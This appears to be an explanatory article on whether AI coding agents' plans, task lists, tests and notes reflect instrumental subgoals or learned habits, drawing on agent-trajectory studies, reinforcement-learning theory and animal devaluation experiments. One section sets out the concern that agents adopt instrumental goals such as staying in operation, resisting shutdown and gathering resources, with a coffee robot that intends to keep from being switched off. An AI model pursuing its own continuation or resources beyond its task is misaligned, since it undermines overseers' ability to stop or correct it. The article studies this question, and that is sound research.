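# Plans, task lists and tests written by AI agents: subgoals or work habits

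## Plans, task lists and tests in the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a typed command or a mouse click, reads the result and chooses again, until it submits its work or runs out of budget. Agents now write and repair software, and some operate a computer through its screen. On longer jobs, they often write a plan, tick off items on a task list, write small programs to test their own code and leave notes on their progress, all without being asked. Human engineers do much the same, so it is unclear whether an agent writes a plan because the plan helps with the job or because the model learned from engineers, who write plans.

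### The loop and the record it leaves

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold (or harness), sends the model its instructions and a description of its tools, runs the commands the model writes, and returns their output. Some of what looks like the agent's own behavior comes from the scaffold. If the scaffold supplies a task-list tool, or an instruction to write a test before editing anything, the resulting list or test is partly due to the scaffold's designer.

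A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) define it as a sequence of triples (t, a, r), one for each round, where t is a "thought", the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts; a is the action; and r is the result, such as a compiler's error message. They collected 120 trajectories from three software agents, with a total of 2,822 rounds, or about 24 per attempt. Designers cap the number of rounds to control the cost; one of the three agents had a limit of 40 and another a limit of 100.

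Trajectories are the main evidence about plans and tests, but they need careful reading because an agent may announce a step in a thought and then not take it. Bouzenia and Pradel therefore labelled by hand whether each action matched the thought before it. Mismatches were rare but strongly associated with failure or higher cost.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. Every round adds a thought, an action and a result to the text the model must read next, and a single test run can print thousands of lines, so a long enough task outgrows the window. The scaffold then cuts the oldest rounds or replaces them with a summary. The model loses whatever the summary leaves out, which may include its reason for rejecting an earlier fix. An agent that wrote its reasons to a file on disk can still read them.

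### One bug fix from start to finish

Suppose a user of a Python calendar library reports that a weekly event starting on Monday 28 December 2026 never shows up in January. An agent receives the report, a copy of the code and an instruction to fix the bug. The steps in this example are ordinary.

The agent first lists the files, opens the module for repeating events and searches for the function that works out the next date. That function keeps a date only if its week number is higher than the previous date's. The 28th of December falls in week 53 and the following Monday in week 1, so every date in January fails the comparison.

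Before changing anything, the agent writes a plan to reproduce the fault, compare whole dates instead of week numbers, run the project's existing tests, and check whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere. It then enters the four steps in a task list, each with a status such as "pending" or "done". The plan and the list overlap a good deal at this point, but the agent keeps updating the list as it works and may never return to the plan.

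Next the agent writes a test, a dozen lines of code that request the first three dates of the event and compare them with 28 December, 4 January and 11 January. The library returns only the first date, so the test fails. This confirms that the agent has found the reported fault. A self-written test is any program that an agent writes during a task to check or inspect the code it is working on.

The agent edits the comparison and reruns its test, which passes. The project's own tests pass too. The agent then searches for the same comparison, finds a second copy in the module that sends reminders, and adds a fifth item to its list. It also saves a note recording what it changed, why the week numbers were wrong, what remains to be done and which command runs the tests. The note is a checkpoint, a saved state or note that the agent can resume from or return to. If the context window fills up,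 the agent can continue from the note. It then repairs the reminders, marks the last item as done and submits.

Bouzenia and Pradel sort their agents' actions into eight kinds: exploring, locating, searching, reproducing the bug, generating a fix, running tests, refactoring (tidying the code) and explaining. Most of the actions in the calendar example fit these categories, but none of the eight covers keeping a task list or saving a progress note.

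After the agent submits its change, SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports, runs its own tests on the changed code, and the attempt succeeds if they pass. The plan, the list, the agent's own test and the note do not count toward the score. For a bug as small as the one in the calendar, the agent could probably have gone straight from reading to editing and received the same score.

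In the trajectories that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, successful attempts mixed exploring, explaining, fixing and testing, while failed ones tended to repeat the same action or produce one fix after another without testing in between. This difference does not establish that testing helps, because the sample contained only about ten successes per agent and a hard bug could cause both the repetition and the failure.

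### Three stages of training

A model could have picked up such behaviour at any of the three stages described in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025).

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Zhang and colleagues describe this as behaviour cloning, or copying. Programmers' public text includes bug reports, to-do lists and much advice about writing a failing test before changing the code. A model that predicts such text well has learned what these routines look like.

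In demonstration training, developers narrow what the model copies by fine-tuning it to reproduce recorded examples of good work by people or stronger models. For an agent, the examples are whole trajectories, including plans and tests. Zhang and colleagues note that good demonstrations are hard to obtain in quantity. This scarcity is one reason for the next stage of training.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the actions in its better-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to show it how. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly treated one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, the span of activity over which training computes one reward. For an agent the episode is usually a whole task with many steps. Zhang and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to increase as

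J(θ) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, sₜ for the state of the files and the machine at step t, aₜ for the action at that step, and R for the reward. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less, and E means the average over the trajectories that the model produces. R takes one value when the agent completes the task, for example when the tests pass. Designers may add smaller rewards for progress along the way. At every other step R is zero.

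When training rewards only outcomes, writing a plan earns no reward of its own. It is reinforced only when its trajectory ends well, as is any useless step in the same trajectory, so this training favours steps that help but also keeps some that don't. A model that learns by copying can pick up a routine without the reason for it. A finished model has usually been through all three stages, so the presence of a plan in its trajectory does not alone show which stage taught the model to write it.

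### How long the tasks are

An agent seldom needs a progress note for a ten-minute job, but may be unable to finish a job of several days without one. The usual measure of how long a task an agent can handle is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which an agent succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people timed are also new to the project, so they take longer than its regular staff would.

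The tasks have grown quickly on this scale. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes in 2025. By early March 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was around 12 hours, though Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and did not take the figure literally. In May METR warned that its tasks could no longer support estimates above 16 hours. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), draws on a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.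 The length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a work week into about two days or a little over two weeks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

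Time horizons are shorter on ordinary work. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described an internal system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company reported on research tasks its staff had delegated to agents. The agents finished 46% of those that take a person two to four hours without help. That is close to METR's 50% threshold, on tasks that take less than a tenth of a work week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) finds a wider gap at an 80% success rate. Extrapolations of METR's chart give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than Google's. By those figures, the internal horizons are only about 12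 minutes of human work for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The difference probably comes largely from the tasks. METR built its earlier suite from self-contained problems with clear criteria that a program can check, whereas delegated work is messier. Outcome-based reinforcement learning also works best on problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, makes that connection for coding and mathematics and adds that models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Still, OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours, and a job of that length has many intermediate results that an agent can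 aim at or lose track of.

### Subgoals, habits and goals beyond the task

This raises two questions. The first is whether the plans, lists, tests and notes are instrumental subgoals or work habits. An agent pursues an instrumental subgoal because it helps reach another goal, and drops it when it no longer helps. A work habit is a routine that a familiar kind of situation triggers, whether or not the routine is useful there. The second question is what the answer implies about how an agent will behave outside its assignment, especially whether it will pursue goals that nobody gave it.

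People who worry about advanced AI often worry that a system will hold on to an aim after its task is over, or when the people in charge want to stop or redirect it. Part of their argument is that staying in operation, keeping access to a machine and gathering resources would all help with a great many final goals (the things an agent pursues for their own sake), so a capable planner might adopt them as intermediate goals whatever its developers had built it to do. A coding agent that saves a checkpoint in case of interruption does something faintly similar on a very small scale. If it saves the checkpoint because it has worked out that an interruption would lose the result, then training has produced some of the means-end reasoning that the argument depends on. The checkpoint is much weaker evidence if the agent saves it because checkpoints come at that point in the trajectories it learned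 from. Habits can still do harm, as when an agent runs its usual clean-up command in a folder that holds someone's only copy of a file, but that is a different kind of failure and calls for different precautions.

Agents may write plans and tests for the same ordinary reason engineers do, which is to catch mistakes. A model that learned from engineers' text and was then rewarded for working code could do this without any goal that lasts beyond the task. A subgoal can be genuine and still end with the task. Once the calendar shows its January dates, for example, the agent no longer needs a passing test. Different behaviours may also have different explanations, since the same agent might write tests for a reason and plans out of habit.

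## How an instrumental subgoal differs from a work habit

An agent that writes a test for a reason and one that writes a test out of habit can leave identical trajectories on a single task. Telling them apart requires distinguishing where the behaviour came from and what sustains it now. The behaviour came from training, in which the model either copied it or earned reward in attempts that contained it. The agent may now repeat it because it is useful for the current task, or only because the situation resembles those in which the model learned it.

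How an agent learned a behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it is a subgoal or a habit. An agent can use a plan as a subgoal even if it learned to plan by copying engineers, and it can write tests out of habit even if reward strengthened that behaviour, as these invented examples show.

| Origin | Sustained by usefulness (subgoal) | Sustained by the situation (habit) |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from people or other models | The agent learned from programmers' writing to reproduce a bug before fixing it. It skips this step when the bug is a spelling mistake in the manual. | The agent ends every plan with "update the changelog", as many engineers do, even in projects that have no changelog. |
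| Strengthened by reward | Training attempts that ran the project's tests before submitting scored better. The agent runs them too, except in a project whose tests no longer work. | The training machines always lacked some package, so installing packages first paid off. The agent still reinstalls them on a machine that has everything. |

A subgoal and a habit differ in what the agent would do if the step stopped helping, so a trajectory in which the test was useful fits either one. An agent that tests everything out of habit gains as much from a good test as an agent that tests for a reason.

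### Routines that an agent can interrupt

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed the option as a way to describe behaviour that lasts longer than one action in reinforcement learning. An option is a routine with three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the agent may start the routine, π is a policy that gives the probability of each action while the routine runs, and β gives the probability that the routine ends in each state the agent reaches. In their example of opening a door, I contains the states where a door is present, π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β ends the routine once the door is open. A coding agent's test-writing could have the same form, starting when there is a bug report and code to run, and ending when the test fails in the way the user described.

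A habit fits this description as well as the pursuit of a subgoal does. The two differ when a routine stops being useful halfway through. Let Q(s, o) be the reward the agent can expect from state s if it carries on with option o, and V(s) the reward it can expect if it stops and chooses again. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that breaks off whenever Q(s, o) < V(s) does at least as well from every state as one that always finishes, and strictly better from any state where it has some chance of breaking off. In one simulation, the agent crossed a plane by way of landmarks, with one option for travelling to each. It took 600 steps when it finished every option and 474 when it broke off early, which let it cut the corners. The best possible route took 425.

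An agent acting from habit resembles the one that travels all the way to each landmark. Sutton and colleagues use "subgoal" more narrowly, for a score g(s) that the designer assigns to the states where an option may end. For example, the intended hallway scores 1 and every other way out of a room scores 0. Training then improves the option's policy, π, at reaching that hallway. They took the subgoals as given and left open where they come from. A routine trained toward such a subgoal can still run as a habit afterwards if the agent never checks whether the hallway is currently worth reaching.

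They also point out that options can help an agent calculate values faster, even if it abandons each option after a single step. By analogy, an agent might gain from writing a plan that it never follows.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to small language models. The agent writes a subgoal in words, such as heating an object, and on each turn decides whether to keep it or switch to a new one. In simulated household tasks, an agent trained with an existing method replaced a subgoal it had held for only one turn on 55% of all turns, and kept an old one too long on 15%. Small penalties for both errors cut these rates to 7% and 10%, and success rose from 83% to 91%. The penalties depended on the subgoal's age, with 2 and 8 turns as the reference points. The rates therefore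 measure how long subgoals lasted, which is only a rough guide to whether the agent dropped them at the right time.

### What an agent intends

An option describes a routine but not the agent's reason for starting it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define such reasons in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends to cause outcome o by taking action a if some other action a′ would be just as good for the agent if it were also certain to cause o. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure of getting the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If he were sure that the car would burn anyway, he would still burn down the garage, so destroying the car was a side effect.

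The definition also covers intermediate steps. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and keep itself from being switched off before the coffee is ready. If any of these results were certain without its help, the robot could skip that step. It therefore intends each of them, including its own continued operation.

The full definition compares whole policies and allows for chance. Suppose the agent follows policy π, and let a setting e be one way in which all the chance events could turn out. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in e if three things exist: a set of variables Y that includes O; a set of settings for each variable in Y (together W, with e in the sets that belong to O); and an alternative policy π̂ that the agent could have followed, such that

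E_π [ Σ U ] ≤ E_π̂ [ Σ U_{Y_π | W} ]

The left side is the total utility the agent expects from π. The right side is the total it expects from π̂ when, in the settings W, every variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π. Both expectations use the agent's own beliefs about the world. No smaller Y or W may satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects and lucky accidents.

In the calendar repair, π might be to write a test and then edit, and π̂ to edit straight away. Let Y be whether the agent finds out if its edit works. If the agent were sure to find out anyway, editing straight away would be at least as good and would save time, so the agent writes the test intending to find out. If an agent would still write the test in that case, it has some other reason for writing it, or no reason.

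Other reasons are common, which is why Y may be larger than O. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get the tax deduction. She would not give if she could have only one of the three. Similarly, an agent may write a test partly to check its edit and partly to leave the project's maintainers a safeguard. If an experimenter guarantees only the check and the agent still writes tests, that does not prove a habit, because the agent may still want to leave the safeguard.

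Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values. They show that this condition matches the one in an earlier formal account of instrumental goals. A progress note has such a path to the final score if the agent may run out of context window and need to read the note. The note probably has no such path on a five-minute task.

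Nobody can yet read a language model's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. It replaces the inequality with a requirement that the agent change its policy when someone fixes the outcomes in Y. The two versions agree if the agent finds a best policy every time outcomes are fixed this way, and chooses π over the alternative only when π yields strictly more utility. Real models meet these conditions approximately at best.

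Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version to an agent that other researchers had trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. Ward and colleagues also told OpenAI's GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and explained that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". Once the user had said "monkey", GPT-4 stopped trying to get that word and turned to "banana", as it should if getting the user to say "monkey" was a subgoal. This was a single demonstration, and the instructions had named the intermediate step.

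Their own counterexample is a bigger problem for testing agents this way. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence revealed what the instructions were for, or made GPT-4 more cautious. The experimenter meant to fix one outcome, the user knowing how to make explosives, but also changed the information GPT-4 had.

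### The devaluation test

Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food. In the final test, pressing the lever brought no food, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others, so they must have combined what they already knew about the lever with their new distaste.

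A rat acting from habit keeps pressing a lever after the food pellet it earns has been devalued. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes such animals as working for a pellet they would reject if offered it. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts Adams's discovery that moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, while rats with much more training do not.

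All these rats learned to press because they were rewarded, so the same origin can lead to either kind of behaviour. Dickinson drew that conclusion in 1985 and doubted that repetition itself caused habits. He proposed that overtrained rats form them because they no longer experience how changes in their pressing affect what they receive. Bouton's laboratory has since found that the predictability of rewards matters too. Its rats could earn pellets by pressing during a half-minute tone. Rats that earned at least one pellet during every tone formed a habit, while the pressing of rats that earned pellets during only half the tones stayed sensitive to devaluation, although both groups had earned the same number of rewards.

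Language models learn very differently from rats, but outcome-based reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. If every training attempt, successful or not, includes a plan, the rewards contain no information about what would have happened without one.

*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) counts an action as goal-directed only if it responds both to changes in the value of its result and to changes in whether it still produces that result. The second kind of change is easier to arrange for a coding agent, because an experimenter can make a test useless but would struggle to make the agent stop wanting working code. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that an animal can fail these checks without acting out of habit. It may be confused or forgetful, or may have trouble connecting what it knows about the action with what it wants.

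They also note that even heavily trained animals adjust quickly when pressing delivers the unwanted food, which is why the usual test withholds it. Coding agents get feedback after every command, so an agent may discover within a few rounds that it learns nothing from its tests. The first test it writes is therefore better evidence of habit than the tenth.

An action can also depend on both habit and purpose. In Balleine and Dezfouli's model, a familiar situation calls up an action or a practised sequence of actions, and the animal carries it out if it values the expected result. An agent might likewise think of writing a test because the situation is familiar, but not write one if there is nothing to check.

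### When persistence is rational

Some persistence with a plan is sensible. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an architecture for an agent with limited capacity to think, in which a major role of plans is to limit the agent's further reasoning. Bratman, a philosopher, developed the idea for people in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017). A partial plan settles some questions about the future, leaves the planner to find the means, and rules out means that conflict with it. A plan can do this only if it is fairly stable, and stability is a norm Bratman attributes to rational planners. For example, someone who has bought a train ticket for Friday does not compare trains with flights again every morning.

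This appears to conflict with the rule of breaking off an option whenever something better is available, but the agent in the landmark simulation had already computed all its values and only had to compare two numbers. A coding agent has to read and reason to find out whether its plan is still the best one, which takes time and fills its context window. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reconsidering takes one minute and that replacing a bad plan saves 20. If the chance that the plan is bad is 2%, reconsidering saves 0.4 minutes on average, less than the minute it takes. If an unexpected error raises the chance to 30%, reconsidering saves 6 minutes on average, so the agent should do it.

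An agent with a real subgoal may therefore keep pursuing it for a while after it has stopped helping. But this persistence, unlike that of a habit, should weaken as evidence against the plan grows or as continuing takes more resources.

### Four tests for agents

These accounts suggest four experiments.

| Change | Prediction if the step is a subgoal | Prediction if the step is a habit |
|---|---|---|
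| Make the step useless | The agent takes it much less often | The agent takes it about as often as before |
| Make the task easier or harder | The agent takes it more on hard tasks, where it repays the effort | The agent takes it equally often on both |
| Forbid the step | The agent looks for another way to get the same result | The agent leaves it out and puts nothing in its place |
| Corrupt the written plan | The agent notices that the plan conflicts with the evidence and repairs it | The agent ignores the plan, or carries out the wrong step |

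An experimenter could make self-written tests useless by supplying a tool that accurately reports, after every edit, whether the bug is gone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, similarly removed the need for a step in a grid world, where a model picked up a key in every run when a locked door blocked its way and in 17% of runs when there was no door. But making a step useless usually changes how the task looks. Bouton reports that habits depend more on their surroundings than goal-directed actions do, and weaken when an animal moves to a new place. An agent that writes tests whenever it sees a folder named "tests" will stop if the experimenter deletes the folder, and its habit will look like a subgoal. A control condition should therefore change the task's appearance while keeping the step useful,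 because an agent pursuing a subgoal should still take the step and one acting from habit may stop.

Hard tasks tend to have long descriptions, so a model that plans more on hard tasks could just have learned to write a plan whenever the description is long. A cleaner comparison uses an easy bug and a hard one with descriptions of equal length. It also includes some tasks easy enough that planning takes more effort than it saves, since an agent that plans for a reason might sensibly plan for every task in a difficult set.

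When an experimenter forbids a step, what the agent does instead is more informative than whether its success rate falls. A fall shows that the step was useful, but a habit can be useful too. An agent that may not create test files for a date function could still run the function from the command line, add a line that prints the dates, or work through the calendar by hand. Any of these suggests that it wanted the information the tests would have given. If it does none of these, that is weaker evidence of a habit, because an obedient agent may read a ban on tests as a ban on all checking.

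Corrupting the plan requires access to the agent's notes. In the calendar repair, the experimenter could let the agent write its plan, then change "compare whole dates" to "correct the time zone". If the agent keeps comparing dates without noticing the change, the written plan was not guiding its work at that point. If it edits the time-zone code, the plan did guide it, but perhaps because the agent habitually follows whatever is in the plan. Following the false step briefly may be reasonable, since an agent has little reason to distrust its own notes. The test is therefore most useful when the experimenter shows the agent clear evidence against the false step, such as output showing that the time zone is already correct, and counts how many rounds pass before the agent repairs the plan.

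### A worked measure

The uselessness test can be scored with one number, S, which is the chance that an agent writes a test when it is useful minus the chance that it writes one when it is useless. In an invented example, Agent A writes tests in 90 of 100 tasks where they help and in 85 of 100 where they cannot, so S = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Agent B writes them in 90 of 100 and 10 of 100, so S = 0.80. Agent A's low score suggests a habit, and Agent B's high score suggests a subgoal. The 95% interval for S is about −0.04 to 0.14 for A and 0.72 to 0.88 for B, so chance does not explain the difference between the agents.

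S can be small because a behaviour is rare. An agent that writes progress notes on 10% of tasks where they help and on 1% of tasks where they don't has an S of only 0.09, although it almost never writes a useless note. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, a study of rats, avoids this problem with an index that divides the difference between presses for the wanted and unwanted rewards by the total number of presses for either. The same calculation gives 0.82 for the note-writer, 0.80 for Agent B and 0.03 for Agent A.

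A more serious problem arises when the agent cannot tell that a test is useless. Suppose Agent C writes a test with probability 0.90 when it believes a test would help and 0.10 when it realises that a test would not. Let d be the chance that it recognises a useless test for what it is, and assume that it always recognises a useful one. On the tasks where tests are useless, it then writes one at a rate of

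0.10 d + 0.90 (1 − d) = 0.90 − 0.80 d

and so S = 0.80 d. If Agent C recognises a useless test only once in 16 times, d is 0.0625, the rate is 0.85 and S is 0.05. These are exactly Agent A's figures, yet Agent C drops the test nearly every time it sees that there is no point. A low S could therefore mean poor judgment about the task, which is the confusion that Balleine and Dezfouli warn about in animals. Arghal and colleagues raise the same objection to behavioural measures of goals in general, since an agent may fail from lack of ability as well as lack of a goal.

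The remedy is to estimate d separately. An experimenter can show a fresh copy of the model the same task and ask whether a test could provide any information that the agent does not already have. Asking the agent itself might prompt it to think about something it would otherwise have ignored. If copies of Agent A answer correctly 95% of the time, and the agent itself notices as often, then an agent with Agent C's dispositions would write useless tests at a rate of 0.90 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.14. Agent A's rate of 0.85 would then be strong evidence of habit. This method assumes that an agent notices during a task whatever a copy can work out when asked, which may not be true.

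A subgoal is easier to tell from a habit when a useless step takes half an hour and a large share of the budget than when it takes two seconds. An agent that takes a step for a reason should stop taking it as the time and budget required increase. If a test takes only two seconds, an agent may reasonably write one even when it is fairly sure that the test is useless, in case the agent is mistaken.

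## Written plans and whether agents follow them

A written plan is text in the context window that the model reads before every action. The plan makes some actions more likely, but the agent can depart from it, because scaffolds generally do not compare the next command with the next step of the plan. In the calendar repair, the agent could write "reproduce the fault" as its first step and then edit the code straight away, and the scaffold would carry out the edit.

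Developers rely on the same mechanism when they put standing instructions for agents in a project file, which the scaffold loads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether 6,541 changes made by agents in 268 projects followed such instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never.

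The most useful experiments change or remove the plan, because an agent's actions can match a plan that did not guide them.

### One plan in eight versions

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *From Plan to Action*. They collected 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a scaffold whose instructions normally include a plan for fixing bugs. They ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's coding model Devstral-small. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks from Python projects, and the rest came from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

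The standard plan has four phases. The agent finds and reads the relevant files (navigation, N), writes a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction, R), edits the code (patching, P), and runs its own tests on the result (validation, V). Liu and colleagues compared this plan with seven alternatives.

| Version | Phases in order | Bugs solved on SWE-bench Verified, against the standard plan |
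|---|---|---|
| Standard | N, R, P, V | (baseline) |
| No plan | None | Fewer with every model |
| No reproduction | N, P, V | Fewer with every model |
| No validation | N, R, P | Far fewer with GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added | Existing tests, N, R, P, V, existing tests | Slightly fewer with Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, clearly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary added | N, R, P, V, summary of changes | About the same, except with DeepSeek-R1 |
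| Reordered | N, P, R, V | Somewhat fewer with Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, about the same with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Reminders | N, R, P, V, repeated every five steps | More with every model |

A program assigned each action to a phase. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

### Scoring compliance

Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of those phases, and A the set of phases that appear in the trajectory. Let i₁ to iₘ be the steps at which the agent first enters each planned phase, listed in the plan's order. Liu and colleagues define three scores:

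Phase compliance: PPC = |Φ ∩ A| / |Φ|

Order compliance: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

Phase fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ A|

PPC is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the most numbers that can stay in the list if the rest are deleted and those remaining must rise. PPF falls below 1 when the agent does things that are not in the plan. Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three, so a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on another:

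PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

Their examples include two agents that failed to fix their bugs. The first started a reproduction test at step 1, began looking around the code at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. The plan puts looking around the code before the reproduction test, so in plan order these steps are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence (1, 8, 10) has three of the four numbers, so POC is 3/4. The agent covered all four phases and added nothing, so PC is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. The second agent read some files, patched the code and submitted. It skipped two of the four phases, so PPC and POC are both 0.5 and PC is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

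Skipping a phase lowers two of the three scores, so an omission reduces PC more than a change of order does. Some sensible behaviour also counts as a violation. The standard plan includes only tests that the agent writes, so an agent that completed all four phases and also ran the project's existing tests would have a PPF of 4/5 and a PC of about 0.93.

### What changed when the plan changed

Without the standard plan, Devstral-small still went through its phases in most trajectories, and GPT-5 mini went through most of the phases but often skipped reproducing the bug. Both solved only slightly fewer bugs than they did with the plan. They evidently learned a default workflow in training, so the fact that they followed the plan when given it is weak evidence that it guided them.

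By contrast, the two DeepSeek models mostly read files, wrote a patch and submitted it when they had no plan. DeepSeek-R1 solved far fewer bugs without the plan than with it, although it had followed the plan least. This suggests that a plan can help even an agent that follows it only loosely. Liu and colleagues think the plan kept both models working on the problem, because their trajectories without it were shorter and often ended too early.

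Other results show that the text of the plan did influence Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. When the plan left out only reproduction, both models reproduced bugs less often than they did with no plan, and they solved notably fewer of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan with a phase missing is worse than no plan. A likely reason is that an incomplete plan discourages a step the model would take without a plan. The size of the harm varied. DeepSeek-V3 lost little when the plan left out validation, a phase it tended to skip anyway. DeepSeek-R1's large losses are hard to interpret, because on 349 tasks without the reproduction phase it wrote its commands in a format that the scaffold could not run. The same fault appeared on 413 tasks when the only change to the plan was a summary added at the end.

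Devstral-small largely ignored the reordered plan and kept reproducing bugs before patching them. Its order score on the bugs it solved was 0.75, the score an agent gets for keeping the old order. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents prioritize an effective workflow over a prescribed order. Reproducing a bug first is useful because a test that fails before the edit and passes afterwards is better evidence that the patch works than a test that has only ever passed. But Devstral-small used the same order when it had no plan, and a fixed routine would produce the same result.

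GPT-5 mini's behavior is better evidence of a subgoal. It often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and used it more on hard ones, as expected if it reproduces bugs to find out what is wrong. Unlike the other models, it was also somewhat more compliant on the bugs it failed to solve. This fits the same explanation because those bugs tend to be harder, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.285). However, reports of easy bugs often point to the faulty code, which could itself be the cue for skipping reproduction, and Liu and colleagues did not vary a bug's difficulty separately from its description.

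Following the plan sometimes made results worse. Each model solved between 11 and 34 bugs without the plan that it had not solved with it. After repeated runs to rule out luck, between 4 and 16 per model remained. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written an incorrect test, and then repeatedly patched the code without passing the test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have remembered the fix from its training data.

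Reminding agents of the plan every five steps raised the number of bugs solved with all four models. This supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion that a plan loses influence as newer text accumulates after it. But overall compliance with the plan rose clearly only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three models, the reminders may have helped by bringing the agent back to the bug when it strayed into unrelated folders, rather than by making it complete more phases.

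On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests and relied on the project's existing ones, and the DeepSeek models often alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation. These tasks are harder, and models are less likely to have seen them in training, but the study does not show which of these differences lowered compliance. The comparison also covers only 31 tasks, because Liu and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had solved with the standard plan.

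People supplied all these plans, and an agent might treat a plan of its own differently. An agent that departs from a plan it was told to follow may have disagreed with it, lost track of it or failed to obey. The four models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 can do much more without guidance.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

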